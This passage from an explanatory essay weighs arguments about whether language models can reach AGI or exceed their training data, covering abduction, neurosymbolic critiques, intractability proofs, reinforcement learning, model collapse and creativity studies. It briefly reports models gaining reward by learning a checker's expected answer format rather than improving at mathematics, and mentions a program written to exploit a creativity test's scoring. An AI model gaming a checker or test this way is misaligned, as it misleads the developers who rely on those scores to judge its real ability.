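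He also concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if it were given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon a nearly correct version in 1913, which set them back two years.

The history shows how Einstein found the principle, but it doesn't rule out other ways of finding it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite two replies, by Zheng-Xin and Farmer, that point to other routes to general relativity and to abduction that needs no bodily experience. They add the example of Max Planck, who explained the radiation of hot bodies in 1900 with the equation $E = h\nu$, which means that energy comes in packets proportional to the frequency of the radiation. Planck didn't need to imagine how anything felt to write it down. Balani and Panda still think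 that LLMs lack something. They argue that a system's mistakes must have physical consequences for it, serious enough to force it to revise its beliefs, and that a finished model with fixed weights faces no such consequences.

Zahavy's own account also casts doubt on the claim that Einstein had no signal to follow. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which clashed with the new theories of electromagnetic fields, and Zahavy grants that an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature. He also quotes Einstein recalling the "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which Newton's theory accommodated but did not explain. A system that searched for contradictions and unexplained coincidences would have had two good starting points, though it might not have reached the equivalence principle from either.

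Results since then have not settled the question. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit debated, because AI systems such as Google's Co-Scientist have proposed hypotheses and laboratory experiments have confirmed some of their predictions. Proposing such hypotheses is abduction in Peirce's ordinary sense. Zahavy could fairly reply that suggesting a cause within an existing science is easier than replacing the principles of physics. But he also says that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, which involve inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. If so, any model that solves them can already make small leaps, and the disagreement is about larger ones.

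*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method requires a problem with an obvious default answer that software can compute and that is guaranteed to be wrong. Researchers can then count how often a model gives that answer anyway. The paper also cites Gangloff's objection that the jump is not a single ability, so one score could hide several strengths and weaknesses.

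Even if Zahavy is right, he has identified a limit of language models, not of machines in general. He proposes giving AI a simulated world to act in, similar to DeepMind's Genie, so that it could cut the lift's cable and see what happens. He restricts the proposal to the physical sciences because mathematicians may draw on more abstract experience. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four separate routes to new mathematical content. Hardly anyone has ever made a discovery like Einstein's, so a system that couldn't make one might still match a well-educated adult, which is all that some definitions of AGI require.

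### Marcus on rules and symbols

Marcus's general argument concerns reliability and abstraction. A conventional program that adds $x$ and $y$ works for any two numbers, even ones nobody has added before, because it applies a rule to symbols. A neural network learns from examples and can fail on cases that differ from them. Marcus therefore expects AGI to need explicit rules and symbols alongside neural networks, a combination called neurosymbolic AI. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, agrees. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she says that networks recognize statistical patterns without inherently understanding concepts, and points to models that fail at arithmetic an elementary school pupil could do.

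In 2025 Marcus found support in a paper by Apple researchers. He called it "pretty devastating to LLMs" in CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. The researchers gave models trained to reason step by step several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed as the stack grew.

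Small error rates add up quickly in this puzzle. With $n$ discs the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a chance of

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

of getting through without a mistake. Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail with as few as eight discs, but he expects more of AGI than of an unaided person, much as we expect more of a calculator.

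A model can avoid the problem by writing a short program and running it. A checker could also review each move. If it caught 99 of every 100 mistakes and the model then corrected them, the chance of success would rise from 36% to 99%. Marcus wouldn't see this as a defeat, since the program and the checker are both symbolic machinery, and he interprets Claude Code's success the same way.

Marcus and his opponents can still disagree about where the symbolic part comes from. If engineers have to design it into the system by hand, Marcus is right that scaling up neural networks leaves out something essential. If a network can learn to write and use whatever programs it needs, the symbolic part is a tool, as pen and paper are for a person. Coding agents are evidence for the second view, but they are weaker evidence for work such as negotiating a contract, where no program can flag the agent's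 mistakes as they happen.

### What researchers expect

Critics often cite the survey in the AAAI report as evidence that most experts are on their side. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them in academia and 53% in North America. Van der Weij, who summarized the results on an online forum, puts the share from companies at 19%. More than 60% of respondents also thought that human-level reasoning would require a large symbolic component, which is close to Marcus's position.

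The 76% may not be a share of all 475 participants, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for instance, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. The answers are also old for this field, since the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the systems people now argue about existed.

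One reason to doubt scaling is the limited supply of text. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate that language models will have used up the available stock of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. The same review notes that the gains from adding computation and data have been remarkably consistent so far. It also describes a stronger version of the sceptical view, in which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. The second condition matters because, even if LeCun is right that LLMs are not enough, the companies building them could still reach AGI if LLMs helped researchers find the missing architecture.

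Newer surveys mostly cover when AGI will arrive or what AI will achieve. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The panel's organizers asked about AGI again in June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). But a forecast date for AGI doesn't show whether the forecaster expects today's methods or new ones to produce it.

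### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which presented what they described as a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows too fast with the problem's size, $n$, for any realistic computer. When $n$ is 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{30}$. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take some 40,000 years to finish the second method.

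The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation $s$ and what a person did in it. From these she must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of those that would be human-like in situation $s$, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, and it can shrink as situations become more complex, though not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. This low bar strengthens the argument, because if making even a barely human-like machine is intractable,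 making a fully human-like one must be too.

The rest is a reduction, which is a standard way of showing that one problem is at least as hard as another:

1. Start with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The solver receives pairs $(x, y)$, in which $y$ is either 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts $y$ perfectly from $x$, or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which.
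2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Give it these pairs, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. See whether the program it produces predicts $y$ better than a coin toss. If so, the first possibility is true, and if not, the second.
4. Her method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nothing can, no such method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", which may look like human minds but are nothing of the sort.

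The flaw is in step 2, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, whereas the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns how people behave may fail on those pairs, and then it can't be used to solve the hard problem. The proof is valid if her method has to work on every such distribution, but then it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

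Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people. If the proof were sound, one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and prove that no computer can learn to classify them, though computers have done so for years. One could even prove that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning system can exploit such regularities, just as some neural networks are designed to exploit the structure of images. By contrast, an unlearnable distribution might contain the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can recover the input.

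A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out algorithms too, including ones that scramble data. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that the behaviour could become much easier to learn if the training data included the intermediate steps. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, neither the machine nor a person without the key would be able to predict the result.

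He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and a better proof of intractability is still conceivable. Such a proof would need a precise mathematical description of how people behave. Even then, it would leave a route to AGI open, because the theorem covers only learning from examples of what people do, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't depend on those examples.

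### Systems that no model can capture

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the broadest claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They are materialists and don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. They argue that intelligence comes from a complex system (a human organism in its natural and social surroundings) and that mathematics can only partly describe such systems. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they say, no computer can reproduce what these systems do.

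Landgrebe and Smith's core technical argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that the history of one path through the system can differ lastingly from the average over all possible paths. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a player starts with £100 and each round of a gamble multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average gain is 5% a round, so after 100 rounds the average across all possible players is more than £13,000. But one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a player with 50 of each ends up with about 52 pence. Machine learning relies on future data resembling past data, and Landgrebe and Smith think this is never assured in human life.

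They answer two common objections well. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that this doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function at all. The second is that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle. They reply that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles. But these replies only show that two arguments for the possibility of AGI are not proofs.

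Landgrebe and Smith's own argument has a similar gap. A model may still do well when the future differs from its training data. It has no guarantee of that, but neither do people. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to unpredictable events without preparation, and say the human brain has it. The brain evidently manages this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so a machine shouldn't need one either. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineers would still need a model of the brain to build something equivalent. But evolution produced brains without modelling anything, and developers built neural networks that produce fluent language without first writing down how language works.

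They also predict that machines will fail on token sequences that were not in their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because almost any long conversation with a chatbot contains sequences that nobody had written before. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of problems, the evidence is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 count against the prediction, although those environments are far simpler than the society people live in.

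## The argument that models can surpass what they were trained on

Many arguments against generative models assume that a system trained to imitate people can at best match them. There are three known ways around this limit. When a model learns from many people, their individual mistakes can cancel out. Someone can also generate many answers and keep the best one, or developers can reward a model for succeeding instead of for resembling its examples.

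### Teachers whose mistakes cancel out

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone whose work it learned from. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts who produced the training data, $\hat{f}$ the model, and $R$ the average score that each gets on some task. The model "transcends" its teachers if

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The paper's first proposition supports the critics. If every expert answers the same questions equally often and the model learns their answers perfectly, the probability it gives each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, its score is the average of their scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's score.

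The second proposition is that if the model's most probable answers score better on average than the best expert's, then sampling at any low enough temperature will also beat that expert. Choosing the most probable answer works like a majority vote among the experts.

Take three chess players, Anna, Ben and Chloe, and four positions, each with one good move and one tempting blunder. The last three columns show how often a model trained on their games would find the good move.

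| Position | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | blunder | good | good | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | good | blunder | good | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | good | good | blunder | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | blunder | blunder | good | 33% | 20% | 0% |

In the first three positions, each player makes one mistake, each in a different position. Each player gets two out of three right, while the model at a temperature near zero gets all three. In the fourth position, Anna and Ben make the same mistake and outvote Chloe, so the model gets it wrong too. This shared mistake removes the model's advantage over Chloe, since both get three out of four right.

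To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the written moves of games from the chess site Lichess, without showing them a board or the rules. One version learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it learned from, probably because stronger players' moves vary less. The researchers did find less variety in that dataset. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may be a noisy version of a 1500-rated one, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one.

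Lowering the temperature improved the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. That fits the idea that the model gained mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. The researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Several of the same researchers went further in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study that used invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew the truth about only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave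 many different wrong ones.

A model can also learn which writers to follow on each subject. When each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, a model trained on the writing of enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. In this setting, the model can be right about a topic even if most people share a misconception about it, provided that they seldom write about it.

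In the hardest test, no single expert knew enough to answer the questions. For example, one expert might know where a composer was born and another who was mayor of that town, and the model had to name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. It got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step. The model was doing more than removing the experts' errors, though Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

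These results explain how a chatbot can know more law and chemistry than any one person whose writing it learned from, but they give much less reason to expect it to write better novels. Voting helps when good answers agree and bad ones differ, and in fiction the reverse is often true. Ten good writers would continue a story in ten different ways, and a phrase that most of them have used is probably a cliché.

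### Keeping the best of many attempts

A majority vote is no use when the right answer is rare. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, the vote will nearly always go to something else. But somebody who can recognize a correct answer needs to see it only once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

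With $p = 0.01$, as in the earlier proof example, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of solving the problem, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

Real problems differ in difficulty, so the gains are usually smaller than the formula suggests. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model solved 7.4% of the problems on a single attempt and 53.3% at least once in 256 attempts. If it had had a 7.4% chance on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved them all in 256 attempts. Instead, it had some chance on about half of the problems and practically none on the others, where a few hundred more attempts would probably achieve little.

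This measure, called pass@k, can overstate a model's ability in two ways. First, a model may reach the right number by luck, through a wrong argument. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems that one model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt was sound throughout. Second, the examiners already have the answer key, but a user who doesn't know the answer has to find the one good attempt among 256, and may pick a wrong one.

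### Rewarding success instead of resemblance

Selection improves what a user gets but leaves the model as it was. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks puts the results of selection back into the model. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

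$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on resembling human work, so the argument that an imitator can't beat the best person it imitates no longer applies. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has led programs to new strategies and superhuman play in games such as Go.

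The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean and the formula gives every attempt a score of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems just out of the model's reach. Without such help, standard training can only reinforce successes the model sometimes achieves on its own, which is why researchers disagree about whether it creates any new ability.

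### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did clearly better on a single attempt, but the original models, called base models, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could. The researchers concluded that the training made models use good reasoning more often but did not teach them new reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning, did extend that range.

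Chen and colleagues think this conclusion rests on a misleading total. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that training made some of them solvable. The total still fell because the model lost more problems that it had occasionally solved before. They attribute this to how developers train models, which includes continued practice on problems the model can already solve. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so more practice on that problem can't add to what the model can solve and only makes its answers more alike. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

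The proposed remedy concentrates training on problems that the model has failed in all eight attempts. It scores each wrong answer as −1 instead of comparing it with the rest of the group, so the model can learn even when every answer is wrong. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems on a 30-problem exam. On the other three tests, the method did little more than match the base model.

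It is hard to show that an ability is new when nobody knows exactly what was in the training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented miniature language. Its rules replace short strings of letters with single letters, and the task is to reduce a long string to one target letter. The pretraining data contained only single steps, such as "ae" becoming "c" and "bc" becoming "a". The harder problems needed more of these steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

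At the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they knew the shortcuts were valid and not lucky guesses.

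They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. It learned to use one kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. But in the miniature language, the shortcuts never reliably appeared when pretraining seldom showed several reductions in a row.

A sceptic could fairly reply that the limit on length made these problems hard, and that the base model might have solved them step by step with a higher limit. But mathematicians also turn long derivations into lemmas so that they can attempt longer ones, and few people would say that they learn nothing by doing so.

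More recent work suggests that a small change inside a model can matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers but replaced its token wherever its top-ranked token differed from the trained model's. This happened at about 4% of positions. Single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough on its own to raise accuracy to 13.2%.

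The first result could support either side. If 96% of the tokens can come from the base model, it already had most of the skill. But a method that favours the base model's more probable answers brought no consistent gain on these problems, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain what the other 4% contributed. The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

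Two other papers from 2026 disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that it builds reasoning paths the base model lacked by perfecting the smaller steps within them. *Ring-Zero*, which describes such training on a trillion-parameter model, reports that hard problems expand what a model can solve, but concludes that the training "cannot fundamentally transcend" the knowledge that pretraining supplied.

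Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so it would produce almost any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. By that standard, the 2026 experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures a base model would practically never produce, as long as the model learned the parts of those procedures in pretraining. Most of those experiments used small models and problems with known answers, whereas larger systems have since solved open problems.

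Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, their finding counts against the idea of a quality ceiling, because it means a base model can do much better than its typical answer suggests and training can make its rare successes common.

### Whether models will decay on their own output

Critics have another reason to expect stagnation. Good human-written text is running short, a limit that *BeyondWeb* (2025) calls a "data wall", and the web is filling with model-generated text. If future models learn mainly from the output of earlier ones, each generation might be worse than the last.

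Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models can degrade when trained on the output of earlier models, an effect they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

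When each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, rare items disappear first. Suppose an unusual phrase makes up one in 1,000 items, and each generation learns from a sample of 1,000. The chance that a given sample lacks the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in such a sample would give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it. Over many generations, the range of outputs keeps shrinking. This is the most troubling form of decay for anyone worried about mediocrity, because it removes unusual phrases and ideas.

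The text about jackrabbits came from an experiment in which each generation's output completely replaced the original articles. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing old data and adding to it. Adding is closer to what happens on the web. In small language models trained on simple children's stories, errors grew from one generation to the next when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that kept errors from growing did not have to come from people.

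They also proved a result for simple linear models. With replacement, the error after $n$ generations is proportional to $n$ and grows without limit. With accumulation, it is at most proportional to

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Accumulation didn't solve everything, though. In a test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses tended to disappear. Low temperatures also made matters worse. When new data replaced old, stories sampled at a temperature of 0.3 led to faster decline than those sampled at 1.0. The setting that helped the chess models surpass their teachers would therefore make them worse teachers for the next generation.

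Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which a small reserve of real data stabilized training. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data don't stop the decline, and its own analysis finds that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

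In practice, developers select synthetic data rather than feed a model its own unsorted output, and the kind of data makes a large difference. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters. Replacing a third of the ordinary web pages in the training text with pages that a model had rephrased let large training runs reach the same error five to ten times faster. Rephrased pages by themselves brought no such gain, and textbooks written by a model did notably worse. The study covered only one round of synthetic data, so it can't show the effect of repeated rounds.

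*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more extreme experiment with small models trained entirely on synthetic exercises and explanations, mostly based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than two otherwise identical models trained on human-written text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. But it did worse than a leading model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, which a limited set of articles couldn't supply.

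This shows that synthetic text can teach a small model more than the same amount of training on human text, if somebody chooses the sources and tasks well. It doesn't show that a model can improve indefinitely by training on its own output, because people wrote the Wikipedia articles and a much stronger model supplied the examples of reasoning.

Filtering may matter as much as the supply of human text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned far more from synthetic examples that had passed a check than from unchecked ones, and in some settings more than from a complete human-written dataset. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also eases the shortage of human text, since it needs problems and a way to test answers but no human-written solutions. But *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that these remedies require somebody who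 controls the training process, knows which model produced the data, or has labels showing what is correct. A company that collects whatever is on the web may have none of these.

### A judge of quality

All of these methods need some way to tell good output from bad. The chess experiment relied on agreement among players, which failed where they shared a mistake. Repeated sampling, reinforcement learning and filtering need a separate checker, and small flaws in it can matter a lot. Suppose a model is right once in 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

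Training with a flawed judge also passes its flaws on to the model. Many mathematical checkers read only a final answer inside a box. Chen and colleagues found that some apparent errors came from how models presented their answers, and attribute part of the early gain from reinforcement learning to models learning the expected format rather than getting better at mathematics.

The judge doesn't need to be as skilled as the model, though, so a system can surpass the people who built it and chose its rewards. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell who has won a game between grandmasters, and a proof checker can verify a proof it could never have found.

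Readers can likewise recognize a better novel than they could write, so their taste could in principle guide a model to write better than they can. *SynthSentry* mentions a proof that repeated training on preferred outputs makes a model satisfy human preferences better, provided that the selection is reliable. Reliability is easy to define for a chess game or a mathematical proof, but for a novel it depends on whether readers agree with one another and would still prefer the same book after finishing it. If developers train a model on hurried choices between opening paragraphs, it will learn to write opening paragraphs that appeal to hurried readers.

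## Why AI outputs resemble each other, and whether that can be changed

Training on readers' preferences can improve each answer a model gives and still make its answers more alike. Variety can only be judged across a set of outputs, so a model can write good individual answers that differ little from one another. For example, if a chatbot gave every bakery in town the same excellent slogan, each owner would be pleased with it until they saw another bakery using it.

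A simple measure of variety is the chance that two people who make the same request get the same idea. If a model gives idea $i$ with probability $p_i$, that chance is

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model chooses evenly among 100 good ideas, the chance that two independent answers give the same idea is 1%. If another model gives one idea 90% of the time, the chance is at least 81%. A judge who reads one answer at a time could give both models the same marks.

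### Tests that score one answer at a time

In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers list ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. Software compares all 45 pairs of words and gives a higher score when their meanings are further apart. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* gives "galaxy, velvet, hurricane" as an example of a high-scoring list and "cat, dog, hamster" as an ordinary one.

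*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and at a high temperature its mean score was higher than 72% of the human scores. But about 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". A later version, GPT-4-turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. The scoring can't detect this repetition because it compares only the words within each list.

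The researchers also tested a wider range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half's average is near the 79th percentile, so a model can fall short of it and still beat most people.

It is uncertain how well the test measures creativity in machines. People who score high also tend to do well on other creative tasks, but a program could score high without any creativity by picking unrelated nouns from a dictionary. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* uses such a program as a baseline, along with one written to exploit the scoring.

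*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) used the same test on 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and found no sign of progress over the previous 18 to 24 months. A University of Essex press release, *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025), reported that GPT-4's performance had fallen by 43–49%.

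The fall comes from comparing two different models. In a 2023 study by David Cropley, who later derived the 0.25 limit, GPT-4 averaged the 83rd percentile of human scores. GPT-4o averaged the 43rd in 2025. Percentiles also exaggerate the change, because scores cluster in the middle, where a small difference moves a model past many people. In raw points, GPT-4o scored about 9% lower than GPT-4 had in another 2023 study. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early version of xAI's Grok all averaged about the 82nd percentile, so the best models' scores on this one test were roughly stagnant from 2023 to February 2025.

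Haase and colleagues also found better evidence for a quality ceiling. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, every model beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores. But on the word test, the models' best list reached the 99.8th percentile. How often models excel therefore depends heavily on the task.

Larger models have since done better on the word test. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. On average, a tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of people's scores, and the gains shrank among the largest models. The same pattern appeared in summaries of film plots.

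### People who take ideas from the same model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers could use AI.

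Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable a story seemed) by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on the word test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI, which is a real effect but far from enough to make the stories interchangeable.

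*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, published in Nature Human Behaviour by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6% of the AI-assisted ideas were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working unaided.

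The toy task was an extreme case, but across all the tasks, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, by Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, reproduced Lee and Chung's analysis and identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which is now old. ChatGPT had improved the ratings of individual ideas in all six original experiments. The Wharton researchers added that participants had typed similar prompts, so part of the overlap came from the users.

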